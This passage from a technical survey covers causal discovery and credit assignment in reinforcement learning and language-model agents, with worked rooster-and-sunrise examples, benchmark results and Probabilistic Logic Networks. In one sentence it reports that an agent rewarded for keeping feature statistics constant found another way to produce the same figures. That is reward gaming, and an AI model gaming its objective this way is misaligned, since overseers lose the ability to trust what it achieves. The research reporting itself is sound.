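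- The node reward pays for bringing one feature to a chosen value while changing as little else as possible.

The rooster would get the edge reward if it crowed and the sun didn't rise. It would get the loss reward in that case and also if the sun rose without a crow.

The test world is a grid in which the agent's health falls at every step and food restores it. Keys open chests, which give reward, and a button switches a lamp that gives none. Food sometimes appears to be present when it isn't, so it is a noisy clue. On map B, the agent must pick up a key before it can reach the food. Map C is larger and random, with the food near the key and the chest far away. On both maps the agent usually has a key when it eats, so the model wrongly learns that keys improve health. To expose the error, the agent has to use up its key on a chest and then eat without one.

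Both random behaviour and ordinary reward-seeking led to the correct model on map A, where everything was placed at random, but almost never on B and C. Agents with intervention rewards found the correct model more often. In ten runs per setting, the loss reward worked best on map B. With the loss and edge rewards, the typical search grew shorter as the agent carried out more interventions. The edge and node methods learned quickly once they had picked the right target, but with more features they often failed to find a useful policy. The researchers didn't test these two methods extensively on C.

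These results come from one small family of worlds with hand-designed features. The interventions also isolated the suspected cause less cleanly than random assignment would, because an agent that gets rid of its key by opening a chest changes several other things on the way. When the researchers rewarded the agent for keeping the averages and variances of the other features constant, it found a new way to produce the same figures. The loss reward is also vulnerable to unpredictable events, since a lamp that flickered at random would keep producing errors, and therefore reward, forever.

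### Agents that choose their own experiments

Cooper and Velasquez mostly avoid the flickering lamp problem by rewarding a reduction in error rather than error itself. In their method, ACE, a small language model proposes four interventions. The program tries each on a copy of its causal model, carries out the one with the best score, and trains the language model to prefer the best proposal to the worst.

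ACE learns from this ranking because the size of the reward keeps changing. Early experiments provide a lot of information and late ones almost none, so the reward falls by a factor of about 500 over training, and an agent that estimates the value of an experiment always has outdated estimates. The order of the proposals changes much less. On a problem with five variables, ACE reached a median error of 0.61, compared with 1.99 for a method that picks the experiment with the most expected information, though there were only five runs of ACE and three of the other method. ACE also starts with the correct causal diagram and estimates only how strongly each cause acts, so it couldn't discover that the crow isn't a cause. It also draws data from the environment to score all four proposals, and a real laboratory would have to pay for that data.

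Other work from 2026 gives general-purpose language models a limited number of experiments. The hardest of these tests is *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which a simulated production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, has started to perform badly. The model has 15 experiments, each on 400 units, to find out which of about 25 controls would repair the system. *ACED* assigns the causal roles at random, so prior knowledge of such systems doesn't help.

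GPT-6 Astra repaired the system and explained the cause correctly in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Chen and colleagues recorded how far each investigation got, counting a control as tested only if the model changed it alone, since otherwise nobody could tell which change had produced the result. The figures below are percentages of cases from each model's first run:

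| Step reached | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | All 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested a control that acts on the cause | 94 | 91 | 59 | 55 |
| Tested it in the helpful direction | 89 | 87 | 44 | 49 |
| Tried a repair that works | 50 | 44 | 39 | 20 |
| Repaired it and explained the cause | 41 | 43 | 17 | 11 |

The two GPT-6 models usually found the right control but often missed the right dose or a necessary second control. When the fault had two independent causes, no model succeeded in more than 6% of cases. A simple script that ranked the controls by their correlation with the output and then tested them found a working repair in 51% of cases, close to GPT-6 Astra's 53%. Correlation is therefore useful for choosing what to test, even where it would be a bad basis for the repair. However, the script couldn't explain the cause well. Knowledge that was useless in this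 test would also help in a real greenhouse.

Observation often can't show which of two correlated variables drives the other, but setting one and watching the other can. More of these experiments don't help a model that misreads the results. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) scored models on how well they identified the direction of such causal links. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 36.1% from observation alone and 31.7% when it could also intervene. Random guessing scored 23.6%, and a standard statistical method with a simple rule for choosing interventions scored 42.7%.

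*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a model could predict well with a poor grasp of causes. On problems with six variables, GPT-5.2 got 92% of its predictions right from observation alone, but its causal diagram scored only 0.47 out of 1. When it mixed observation with intervention, its prediction accuracy fell to 80% and its diagram score rose to 0.80. Models typically stopped with about half of their interventions unused, and failed runs tended to end with a theory that contradicted data the model already had. Making the model check its theory against those data before answering raised accuracy on four-variable problems from 48% to 60%, without further experiments.

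### Waiting for a quiet moment

A learner that can't intervene can still choose which observations to trust. In *On Inductive Learning of Causal Knowledge for Problem Solving*, Ho and Liausvia (2016) wanted a program to learn from videos that lightning causes thunder. They score a possible causal link higher when the second event regularly follows the first and when the first regularly precedes the second. They score it lower when the gap between the events is long or variable, or when many other events occur between them.

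In a video of a city at night, with passing headlights and a blinking beacon, the link from lightning to thunder scored 0.357 in one minute of film and 0.461 in another. In both minutes, this was the highest score for any link between different events, but only by a small margin. The second-highest in the first minute was for a link from headlights to lightning. A second video gave no useful result. In a third, with clear strikes and almost nothing else happening, the link from lightning to thunder scored very high.

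Ho and Liausvia call such clean scenes opportunistic situations. They propose that a program should learn its links there and "lock in" the scores, so that later, noisier scenes can't lower them. This should help against coincidences, because fewer competing events mean fewer candidates for credit, but it doesn't help when two events share a common cause. Every day, the rooster crows in the quiet hour before dawn, and the sun comes up soon afterwards. The crow would therefore get an excellent score, and once that score was locked in, the two mornings when the rooster failed to crow before sunrise couldn't lower it.

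Ho and Liausvia accept that risk to some extent, since they count any consistent sequence as causal if it is useful for solving problems. That is reasonable for forecasting thunder. But a farmer who wants an earlier sunrise needs to know whether the rooster's crowing causes it, and an accident can help show this if it changes the crowing for reasons unrelated to the sunrise. For example, if a fox frightens the rooster into silence on some mornings, and its visits have nothing to do with the sun, they test the link in the same way as silencing the rooster by coin toss would.

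### When the test is too slow, costly or dangerous

Some slow tests can run in parallel. If 770 farms each have a rooster and hens, one morning is enough to test whether the hens' chance of coming rises from 0.5 to 0.6 when the rooster crows, provided the farms are similar and a coin flip decides which roosters crow. Using many farms can't speed up a test of whether crowing causes the sunrise, because all the farms share one sun. The same problem affects any action that changes the whole system at once.

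When the suspected harm is rare, the test itself does damage. Suppose a delivery robot's new route might raise serious accidents from 1 in 1,000 trips to 2 in 1,000. Detecting this takes about 23,500 trips in each condition by the formula above, and those trips would include about 70 serious accidents if the suspicion is right. Developers may be able to use a simulator instead, or re-run a program's recorded steps with one of them changed. But a simulator contains only the causal links its builders put in, so it can't reveal one they missed.

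Fear can also make a false link persist. Suppose the rooster thinks there is a 1% chance that the sun needs its crow, and that a day without sun would be as bad as the effort of 1,000 crows. The expected loss from staying silent one morning is then equal to the effort of 10 crows. If the sun rises anyway, the rooster can give up crowing and save more effort than that in less than two weeks. But if it believes that one missed crow would mean permanent darkness, no saving in effort can justify the risk, and it will crow every morning of its life. It can still safely crow at one in the morning, but that won't show whether the sun would rise without a crow at dawn.

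## Crediting an action against what would have happened anyway

A rooster that believes its crow brings the dawn won't stay silent to test this if it fears permanent darkness, and few learners can run the thousands of trials needed to detect a weak effect. Some credit assignment methods get more information from each trial by comparing an action's outcome with an estimate of what would have happened anyway. The estimate may come from statistics, a model's prediction, or rerunning the same episode with a different choice.

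### Working backwards from the outcome

An ordinary value estimate predicts the outcome from the action. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) instead estimate how probable the action was, given the outcome.

Let h(a|s, Z) be the probability that the agent took action a in state s, given that the return turned out to be Z. As before, π(a|s) is the action's probability under the policy alone. The average return from the state is

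V(s) = Σ_z z P(z|s)

Bayes' rule gives h(a|s, z) = π(a|s) P(z|s, a) / P(z|s), which rearranges to

P(z|s) = P(z|s, a) π(a|s) / h(a|s, z)

Putting this into the first line turns the sum into an average over episodes that began with action a:

V(s) = E[Z π(a|s)/h(a|s, Z) | s, a]

The average return after action a is E[Z | s, a]. The advantage of the action is the difference between the two averages:

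A(s, a) = E[(1 − π(a|s)/h(a|s, Z)) Z | s, a]

Suppose the rooster crows on half of all mornings, chosen at random, and gets a reward of 1 from every sunrise. Knowing that the sun rose doesn't change the probability that the rooster crowed, so h equals π. The term in brackets is then 1 − 0.5/0.5 = 0, and crowing gets no credit on any morning. The plain policy gradient was also zero on average, but on each morning it pushed the policy toward or away from crowing, depending on whether the rooster happened to crow.

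A simple baseline can also remove the credit for a sunrise that was certain to happen, but it doesn't remove credit that is due to luck. If the farmer tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to scatter corn, a baseline of 0.5 leaves the rooster with +0.5 or −0.5 to assign to whatever it did. Hindsight credit is zero either way, because the corn carries no information about whether the rooster crowed.

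When the action does affect the outcome, h differs from π. Suppose the hens come running 90% of the time after a crow and 80% of the time after silence. If the rooster crows half the time (π = 0.5), the probability of a crow given that the hens came is h = 0.45/0.85, or 0.529. Each crow that is followed by the hens' arrival receives a credit of 1 − 0.5/0.529, or 0.056. Averaged over all crows, including those that brought no hens, the credit is 0.05, which equals the difference between the 90% success rate of crowing and the overall rate of 85%.

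The formula requires that the action could have led to every return that occurs in that state. Suppose corn always follows a crow and never follows silence. When p is 0.5, silence is worse than average by 0.5, but the formula gives it zero credit because it multiplies the bracket by a return of 0. The policy still moves towards crowing, but at half the correct speed. Hindsight, like other comparisons, also needs some variety in the agent's behaviour. A rooster that crows every morning has π = h = 1, so its crow gets no credit whether or not crowing works.

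Harutyunyan and colleagues also give a version that conditions on a later state instead of the return. It multiplies each later reward by h(a|s, later state)/π(a|s) − 1, which is positive if the action made that state more likely. Because the agent can calculate this ratio for actions it didn't take, one episode can update all of them.

They tested both versions on small tasks, averaging 100 runs for each result:

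- In a chain of states, every step cost 1, and one action in each state jumped straight to the goal. The state version learned to take the shortcut faster than an ordinary policy gradient. It had the largest advantage when the agent seldom took the shortcut, since the ordinary method then had few examples to learn from.
- In another chain, only the first choice mattered, and the states after it looked alike until the end. With random rewards along the way, the state version coped best. The version based on returns did about as well as the ordinary method, because it had to learn the distribution of the random rewards too.
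- In a choice between two options with average rewards of 1 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, both versions beat the ordinary method. When the researchers hid the state that each choice led to, only the return version still did.

These tasks have a handful of states, and the agent must learn h while its policy is changing. In larger versions, Schubert found that the estimate of h lagged behind the policy. If the rooster's true probability of crowing has fallen to 0.4 but the estimate of h is still 0.5, crowing earns a credit of 1 − 0.4/0.5, or 0.2, for a sunrise it didn't affect. An outdated estimate therefore creates a false link, which in this case pushes the probability of crowing back up.

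When Schubert supplied the exact h, the method clearly beat the ordinary policy gradient on all his tasks. Extra training on episodes from a different policy could make the estimate of h worse. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proposes a better remedy, which is to build the current policy into the estimate as a prior. The network then only has to learn how the outcome changes the probability of the action, and an action gets no credit where the network has learned nothing. Schubert also got better results by giving the estimator information about which parts of the state could affect later outcomes, so that it could ignore the rest.

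### Adding what the learner finds out later

Assuming that crowing never scares hens away, eight in nine of the hens' arrivals after crowing would have happened anyway. Hindsight credit gives every such arrival the same 0.056, which is right on average but doesn't show which arrivals the crowing caused. Zhang warns in his survey that knowing the outcome doesn't separate luck from contribution. To separate them, the learner needs to know something about the luck itself.

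*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a soccer game. Alice, a beginner, plays badly, but her team wins because her partner Megan is very good. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Alice knows nothing about Megan before the game, so her expected return is 0. An ordinary policy gradient therefore reinforces all her bad play with a credit of 1. By the end of the game, Alice knows how good Megan is and can include that in the baseline.

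Suppose a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, and that teams win 95% of their games with a strong partner and 5% with a weak one. With a strong partner, the right baseline is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so a win gets a credit of only 0.1. If half of all partners are strong, knowing the partner's strength lowers the variance of the credit from 1 to 0.19.

In general, the update for each step becomes

(G − V(s, Φ)) ∇ln π(a|s)

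where Φ is whatever the agent learned later, and V(s, Φ) is the average return given both the state and Φ. Mesnard and colleagues prove that this leaves the expected gradient correct if Φ is independent of the action, given the state. They also prove that the variance of G − V(s, Φ) is never greater than with the ordinary baseline V(s).

The independence condition keeps the baseline from biasing the policy gradient, by the same argument as in the proof for simple baselines. The baseline contributes the average of V(s, Φ) ∇ln π(a|s) to the gradient. If Φ is independent of the action, that average is a product of two averages, and the average of ∇ln π(a|s) is zero. If Φ depends on the action, the average no longer splits this way, and the baseline can subtract part of what the action achieved. In the extreme case, Φ is the action itself, so the baseline is the average return for that action.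 Every action then gets zero credit on average, and the agent learns nothing. In a milder case, if Megan played well because of Alice's passes, a baseline that used Megan's performance would take away credit that Alice had earned.

Megan's skill before the game meets the condition, but her performance during it may not. The designer can sometimes use background knowledge to pick information that is guaranteed to be independent of the action, such as the weather or an opponent's hidden cards at the moment of the choice. Otherwise the agent can learn a summary of later events, trained to exclude information about its own actions. If the training does this imperfectly, some bias remains.

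The learner can still use information Φ that depends on the action if it multiplies the baseline by the correction π(a|s)/P(a|s, Φ). If Φ is the return Z, then V(s, Φ) = Z and the corrected credit is (1 − π/h)Z. Hindsight credit is therefore a special case in which the learner later finds out only the outcome.

### The reward or the state it came in

Hindsight credit can also go wrong when the learner conditions on too much. Suppose crowing leaves the rooster hoarse. The state at sunrise then includes the condition of its throat, which shows whether it crowed. If the throat is hoarse, the probability that the rooster crowed is 1. For a rooster that crows half the time, the ratio h/π is then 2 and the weight h/π − 1 is 1, so the crow gets full credit for the sunrise. On silent mornings, silence gets full credit instead. These credits cancel over many mornings, but each morning's update is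 the same as in the plain policy gradient, so using hindsight brings no improvement.

Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023) address this in *Would I have gotten that reward?* with COCOA (counterfactual contribution analysis). The method measures how much an action contributes to obtaining a reward, compared with the other actions the agent might have taken. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) explains that COCOA conditions on a learned description of the rewarding event, whereas the earlier method conditions on the whole state in which the reward arrives. In the rooster example, the event is the sunrise, whether or not the rooster has a sore throat. The probability of a crow given a sunrise is 0.5, so the ratio is 1 and the crow gets no credit.

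Spurious credit returns if the description includes the hoarse throat, and different rewards get mixed together if it omits something that affects the size of the reward. The first problem is severe for language models because the transcript of a conversation contains every earlier action word for word. An estimator that conditions on the whole transcript would therefore assign a probability of 1 to every action the model took.

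### Dividing credit among several actions

A reward often depends on more than one action. Suppose an agent must pick up a key and then open a door, and its policy does each of these half the time. After a success, replacing either action with a fresh choice from the policy would have lowered the chance of reward from 1 to 0.5. Crediting each action with that loss gives a total of 1. But replacing both would have lowered the chance only to 0.25, so their combined credit should be 0.75.

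The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, solves this by averaging over every order in which the actions could be replaced. Replacing the key first lowers the outcome by 0.5. Replacing it after the door lowers the outcome by another 0.25. The key's share is the average, 0.375, and by symmetry the door gets the same. The two shares add up to 0.75, and an action that makes no difference in any order gets no credit.

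*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) applies this to whole episodes. An episode with T actions has 2^T sets of actions to replace, more than a million for 20 actions, so the method samples a few sets. For each set, it re-runs the episode, reusing the recorded events while the new run matches the old one and drawing new events once they differ. Each re-run helps estimate the credit of every action in the episode.

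One test separated skill from luck. The first of the agent's 100 actions chose between a skill branch and a luck branch. On the skill branch, the last action decided whether the agent earned 1 or 0, while on the luck branch a coin toss decided this, whatever the agent did later. Li and colleagues ran each method 50 times, with up to 3,000 episodes per run. When rewards had no added noise, several older methods did as well as the new one or better. With noise of standard deviation 3 on every reward, the new method beat all of them, including hindsight credit, Mesnard's method and COCOA. It ran each episode twice, which doubled the steps per episode, but it needed at most a quarter as many episodes.

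Another test was a combination lock that required up to 25 correct choices in a row, with a shortcut at each step worth about half as much as finishing. Every run began with one successful episode in memory. All the older methods had failed by 15 steps. The new method still learned beyond that, though less reliably on the longest chains, and only when it also replayed the parts of episodes with the most credit. This result is less impressive than the first because the method re-ran each episode 16 times, so it needed fewer episodes than the other methods but didn't use less simulation overall.

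The credit an action gets also depends on what replaces it in the comparison. In a small grid world, the agent needed 13 steps to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. When random actions replaced the agent's own, nearly every step up to the door got equal credit, because one wrong step would have spoiled the plan. When the replacements came from a policy that could already walk to the goal but ignored walls, the steps after the door got almost no credit, while fetching the key and opening the door still got credit. Neither result is wrong, because a step's contribution can only be measured relative to a chosen alternative.

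Li and colleagues' method assumes that a different action brings a fresh random draw. Suppose the farmer who tosses a coin for corn, regardless of crowing, gives the rooster corn on a morning when it crows. Half the time the replacement action is also crowing, and the recorded corn stays. Otherwise the replacement is silence, the method tosses a new coin, and corn appears half the time. The average with the replacement is 0.75, so crowing gets a credit of 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 for that morning. When the rooster crows and gets no corn, the credit is −0.25. These credits cancel on average, which is enough for correct learning in the long run. But if the farmer's coin would have landed the same way whether or not the rooster crowed, crowing should get zero credit on both mornings.

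### The same luck, a different choice

Let U be the outcome of the original episode and U′ the outcome with a different choice. The variance of their difference is

Var(U − U′) = Var(U) + Var(U′) − 2Cov(U, U′)

If the two runs have separate luck, the covariance is zero and the variances add up. If both runs meet the same random events, whatever helps one usually helps the other. The covariance is then positive, and the common luck drops out of the difference. When the two variances are equal and the outcomes have correlation ρ, the formula becomes

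Var(U − U′) = 2Var(U)(1 − ρ)

The average difference is the same in both cases, since each run on its own is still an ordinary random run. Sharing luck therefore changes only the noise. (If luck that helped one choice harmed the other, the covariance would be negative and sharing would make things worse.)

Suppose the hens come 60% of the time after a crow and 50% of the time after silence. Give each morning a luck number between 0 and 1, and let the hens come if the number is below the success rate. With separate numbers, the variance of the difference is 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.49. With the same number for both runs, the outcomes differ only when it falls between 0.5 and 0.6, so the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The earlier formula for the number of trials then gives:

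| Success with the action | Success without it | Pairs needed with separate luck | Pairs needed with the same luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 91 | 32 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 385 | 71 |
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 1,562 | 150 |
| 0.51 | 0.50 | 39,237 | 778 |

When both actions are compared under the same luck, halving the effect doubles the work instead of quadrupling it. This is the best case, because in this example the better action never does worse than the other on the same morning.

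Unlike a farmer's morning, a computer program can often be rerun with the same luck. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) uses this to train language models that answer questions with a search engine. A language model picks each token at random in proportion to its probability, which it can do by adding a random number to every candidate's score and taking the highest. If the search engine and the grading are deterministic, these random numbers are the only source of luck in the episode.

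Their method, TWICE, replaces the model's choice at one turn, such as a search query, and then continues with the random numbers of the original episode. It labels each number by turn, line and position, so the next turn uses the same numbers even if the new query is longer than the old one. Using one random seed for the whole episode works less well, because a single extra token changes which random number each later token gets. In their tests, using a single seed reduced the correlation between the paired outcomes from 0.57 to 0.29.

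To check the credit itself, Surio and colleagues took 1,036 decisions and estimated the true advantage of each from 128 re-runs. They then counted how often each method gave credit of the wrong sign, leaving out decisions with a true advantage smaller than 0.05 in either direction. The table also shows the average percentage of correct answers on seven sets of questions, for a model with three billion parameters:

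| Method | How it assigns credit | Wrong sign | Correct answers | Tokens generated, relative to GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Same credit for the whole episode | 31.8% | 37.4% | 1.0 |
| CRR | One alternative with separate luck | 21.7% | 40.3% | 1.7 |
| VinePPO | Re-runs from before and after each turn | 18.6% | 40.8% | 3.2 |
| TWICE | One alternative with the same luck | 6.9% | 42.7% | 1.7 |

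CRR is the fairest comparison for TWICE because it has the same budget and differs mainly in how it handles randomness. Sharing randomness removed about two thirds of the wrong signs but added only 2.4 points to the share of correct answers. When the researchers gave TWICE separate randomness and changed nothing else, its share of correct answers fell by 1.5 points and its rate of wrong signs rose to 20.4%. So most mistakes in credit seem to average out over training or affect decisions that hardly matter, though removing them still helps.

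Using the same random numbers in both runs helps most when an action has a small effect. The correlation was 0.72 for decisions that made almost no difference and 0.21 for decisions that made a large difference, because a large effect soon leads to a different conversation, where the same random numbers no longer produce the same words. When an action is idle, the second run usually ends just as the first did, so the action correctly gets exactly zero credit.

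TWICE needs tools that return the same result each time. When Surio and colleagues randomly replaced 30% of the retrieved passages, the correlation fell to 0.36, though TWICE still beat CRR by 1.7 points. They haven't tested it on research tasks with dozens of searches, where small differences have longer to grow. TWICE also credits a whole turn at once, so a useful query gets the same credit as the idle reasoning before it.

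### Running the alternative or guessing at it

When a language model works with tools or other models, a developer can either run the alternative to an action or have a model predict its outcome. Zhang ranks evidence from real runs above predictions. If the developer restores the situation before the action, executes both choices and continues each in the same way, the average difference in reward measures a causal effect. Scores from a judge or a learned model are only predictions until someone has checked them against such runs, though they can still be useful for training.

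*The Trace Is the State* (2026) describes a team of language models that communicate only through a shared record. To credit one message, a method called C3 resets the team to the moment before it, substitutes another message and lets the team continue. The estimate is unbiased, and in tests with teams of two to ten models it agreed with an independent reference nearly as well as two such references agreed with each other. Training on these estimates produced a better team with fewer tokens. The method depends on the record holding everything the models read. If one of them also consulted a live website that has since changed, resetting the team to the earlier record won't fully recreate the original situation.

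*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), or CCPO, assigns credit by removing a whole team member. When a thinker advises a solver, the thinker's credit is the pair's reward minus the reward the solver gets working alone. This measures whether the advice helped, but it is less informative about which advice helped, because the solver's solo result doesn't depend on what the thinker wrote. By the proof for baselines, subtracting such a quantity leaves the expected update unchanged. The subtraction can remove the effect of question difficulty, but only the pair's reward distinguishes good advice from bad advice on the same question.

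HCAPO, from *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), tells the model how the episode ended and uses the model's own reasoning to estimate how probable each action was given that ending. The ratio of this estimate to the action's original probability serves as h/π. Nothing has to run again, so the method works even when the situation can't be restored. But the credit can be no better than the model's understanding of causes. If a model has wrongly learned that crowing makes the sun rise, telling it that the sun rose pushes its estimate of h for crowing above π, and crowing earns credit without any evidence from the world. The paper acknowledges that a small model may give imprecise credit, and that knowing the ending puts the model in situations unlike those it normally acts in.

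Guessing isn't always cheap either. *GraphHCA* (2026) timed HCAPO's credit step at about 10 seconds, the slowest of the methods it compared, and replaces the guess with a ratio of success rates:

h/π = P(success | next state) / P(success | current state)

If the agent's chance of success was 0.4 before a search and 0.6 after it, the ratio is 1.5 and the search gets positive credit. This calculation doesn't rely on the model's assumptions about causes. But if the search engine happened to return an unusually good page, the next state includes that page, and the query gets credit for the luck.

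Re-running also has a technical weakness. Many methods restore a language model to an earlier point by giving it the earlier text again. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) points out that the internal state the model computes from that text may differ from the state it had while writing it, and that the methods that rely on this shortcut, including C3, don't measure the difference. Ordinary servers also process requests in changing groups, which can slightly alter the results of the same calculation. A small numerical change can change which token the model chooses, and the rest of the answer may then change too. Zhang proposes repeating branches that should be identical and measuring how much their outcomes vary. If two copies of the same choice differ as much as two different choices do, the comparison hasn't shown that the choice mattered.

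### Whether the common cause has to be visible

Hindsight credit starts from correlations between actions and outcomes, so a hidden common cause can lead it to credit an action that had no effect. In the deaf farmer's yard, the rooster crowed on 100 of 200 mornings, and on 74 of the 100 mornings with corn. If the learner's state leaves out the lamp, the probability of a crow is 0.5 on any morning (π) and 0.74 on mornings with corn (h), so each crow that came before corn gets a credit of 1 − 0.5/0.74, or 0.32. Adding the lamp to the state removes this credit, because the rooster crowed on 80% of all lit mornings and on the same share of lit mornings with corn (72 of 90).

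Mesnard's method can use later information only if it is independent of the action, given the state. A lamp that wakes the rooster isn't independent of the crow unless the state already includes the lamp, so learning about the lamp afterwards doesn't solve the problem. As with simple baselines, the problem arises in records of someone else's behaviour, or when the state leaves out something the policy used.

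The proxy study by da Costa Cunha and colleagues fits this pattern because its better program received a noisy reading of the hidden factor. The remedy therefore needed the factor to be visible, at least indirectly.

Restoring the situation, by contrast, would remove the false link even if nobody had noticed the lamp. If someone could return the yard to the moment before a crow and try silence instead, the lamp would be lit in both runs or dark in both, so corn would appear equally often with and without the crow. The person restoring the yard doesn't have to know the common cause, as long as the restored yard includes it.

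## How a logic-based reasoner uses background knowledge to weaken a false link

Nobody can reset a real farmyard to the moment before a rooster crows and test whether the sun rises without the crow. But an agent that has only a long record of habitual crowing may still know things about sounds, forces and the sun that make it implausible that crowing causes sunrise. Some reasoning programs store such knowledge as explicit statements, so a general fact can weaken a particular causal link without a new experiment. *Probabilistic Logic Networks* (Goertzel, Iklé and colleagues, 2008), a book about a reasoning system of the same name (PLN), uses the rooster as a worked example.

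Each statement in PLN carries two numbers. Its strength is usually a probability, and its confidence reflects the amount of evidence behind that probability. If n observations support the estimate, the confidence is

n / (n + k)

where k is a constant that the designer chooses. With k at 10, ten observations give a confidence of 0.5 and 90 give 0.9. A predictive implication from A to B is a statement of this kind about time. Its strength is the share of situations with A in which B follows within a stated interval.

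### From a prediction to a plan

The book's main example of planning is a game of fetch in a simulated world. An automated teacher first rewarded the agent for lifting a ball, and later only for carrying the ball to the teacher and dropping it there. A separate program searched the agent's experience for frequent sequences of events and turned them into predictive implications. The planner then worked backwards from the reward:

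- Reward follows if the agent is holding the ball, has gone to the teacher and tries to drop the ball (strength 0.8, confidence 0.01).
- The agent is holding the ball if it has gone to the ball and lifted it (strength 1, confidence 0.01).
- An agent that tries an action it is able to do will then have done it (a rule supplied by the designers).

The agent can try any action at will, so the search ends there. The chain, read forwards, is the plan to go to the ball, lift it, go to the teacher and drop it. The planner initially assigned strength 0.80 and confidence 0.0099 to the prediction that this plan would bring a reward, and both numbers rose towards 1 as the run continued. Goertzel and colleagues describe the experiment as a basic check that the parts worked together and acknowledge that much simpler programs can play fetch just as well.

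The first two statements only record which events followed which. If the agent had wagged its tail whenever it dropped the ball, the frequent sequence and the plan could both have included the wagging. Similarly, if a planner has sunrise as its goal and a strong link from crowing to sunrise, it will produce a one-step plan to crow.

The strength of the link passes straight into the plan. PLN estimates the probability of B from a link A → B by

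P(B) = s × P(A) + d × (1 − P(A))

where s is the link's strength and d is a default probability for B when A is absent, such as 0.02. If the rooster is certain to crow, P(A) is 1 and the estimate is simply s. With s at 1, a crow at one in the morning should bring the sun up by two.

### Small forces and large objects

Goertzel and colleagues describe two ways to avoid this mistake. The reasoner can identify rival causes and test them against the suspected one, or it may already know that the suspected cause has no plausible way of working. Their rooster argument takes the second course, using three background statements:

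| Statement | Strength | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Small force → movement of a large object | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Rooster crows → small force | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sun rises → movement of a large object | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Conclusion: rooster crows → sun rises | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Direct observation: rooster crows → sun rises | 1.00 | c |

(The sun only seems to move because the earth rotates, but the earth is a large object too.) PLN must then merge two estimates for the same link. The result depends on c, the confidence gained from counting dawns.

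The book gives the conclusion without the arithmetic, but its formulas for chaining statements show where the zero comes from. Suppose small forces occur in half of all hours, large objects move in a tenth of them, and the sun rises in one hour in 24. Chaining the first two statements gives the strength of the link from a crow to the movement of a large object:

0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × (0.1 − 0.5 × 0) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.002

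A second formula then uses Bayes' rule to reverse the link from sunrise to movement, and gives the link from crow to sunrise a strength of about 0.001.

The first step assumes that a large object moves as often after crowing as after other small forces. In the farmer's record, it moves far more often after crowing, because every crow comes just before a sunrise. The assumption is reasonable if the question is what crowing can cause, but it contradicts the record of what follows crowing, so the calculation removes the correlation by assuming that it doesn't exist.

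### Two kinds of evidence

The book uses the term "extensional evidence" for evidence from counting, which involves comparing the members of two sets, such as the hours with a crow and the hours with a crow followed by a sunrise. Intensional evidence comes from comparing the properties of things. No whale is a fish, so an extensional link from whales to fish has a strength of 0. But whales share many properties with fish, and the book's example gives the intensional link a strength of 0.7.

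To decide which properties belong to a thing, PLN can measure how strongly F is associated with G by

P(F | G) − P(F | not G)

with negative results set to zero. This is the contingency again. A property counts as a pattern in G if it is associated with G and also simpler than G.

Goertzel and colleagues expect the link from the rooster's crow to the sunrise to have high extensional strength and low intensional strength, and they treat that combination as a sign of a false cause. General knowledge about events like crows, coughs and footsteps makes it unlikely that a crow would cause an event like a sunrise, a landslide or a tide.

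The low intensional strength must come from that general knowledge, because the farmer's record alone would give a high one. PLN defines the intensional form of a predictive implication by comparing the properties of situations with A to those of situations in which B follows A. In the record, every hour with a crow is followed by a sunrise, so the two sets of situations are identical. They share all their properties, and the intensional strength is also 1. A reasoner with only this record would find no disagreement between the two kinds of evidence.

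Another difficulty is that the book's general definition makes a mixed link true if either the extensional or the intensional link holds. The mixed link therefore can't be less probable than the more probable of the two, so strengths of 1 and 0 would leave the rooster's link at 1. The argument works only with the book's other method, a weighted average, in which a well-supported 0 can pull down a 1.

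### Simple mechanisms

Goertzel and colleagues add that a reasoner should look for a concrete function from the cause to the effect, and should take the causal claim more seriously if that function is simple. For the crow that brings the hens, the function is simple: the hens hear a sound they associate with food and run towards it.

Simplicity changes the evidence count but not the strength. Suppose two proposed mechanisms each rest on 100 observations, and the designer doubles the count for the simple one and halves it for the complicated one. Later averages then use counts of 200 and 50. The book doesn't specify how large this adjustment should be.

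Simplicity is also hard to judge without background knowledge. "Crowing raises the sun" is a much shorter theory than an account of the solar system, so it might count as simpler under one of the book's measures of complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a pattern. The book also measures complexity relative to what the reasoner already knows. To someone who knows that the earth turns, the sunrise needs no further explanation, whereas crowing that moved the sun would require a new force. A preference for simple mechanisms therefore helps a reasoner that already has the right background knowledge, but it is a poor substitute for that knowledge.

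The book deals separately with conditions that are necessary but uninteresting. A fire needs oxygen as much as it needs the match, yet people usually credit the match. Besides strength and confidence, the larger system around PLN gives each statement an importance value, which estimates how useful the statement will be. The link from oxygen to fire has high strength and confidence but low importance, unless the system has to work where oxygen runs short.

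### How many dawns outweigh the physics

PLN's basic rule for merging two estimates of the same link is an average weighted by the number of observations behind each:

s = (n₁s₁ + n₂s₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

To use it on the rooster, we first convert the background conclusion's confidence into a count. Solving n/(n + k) = 0.99 gives n = 99k. With k set to 10 for illustration, the background knowledge counts as 990 observations with a strength of 0. After m dawns, the merged strength is m/(m + 990).

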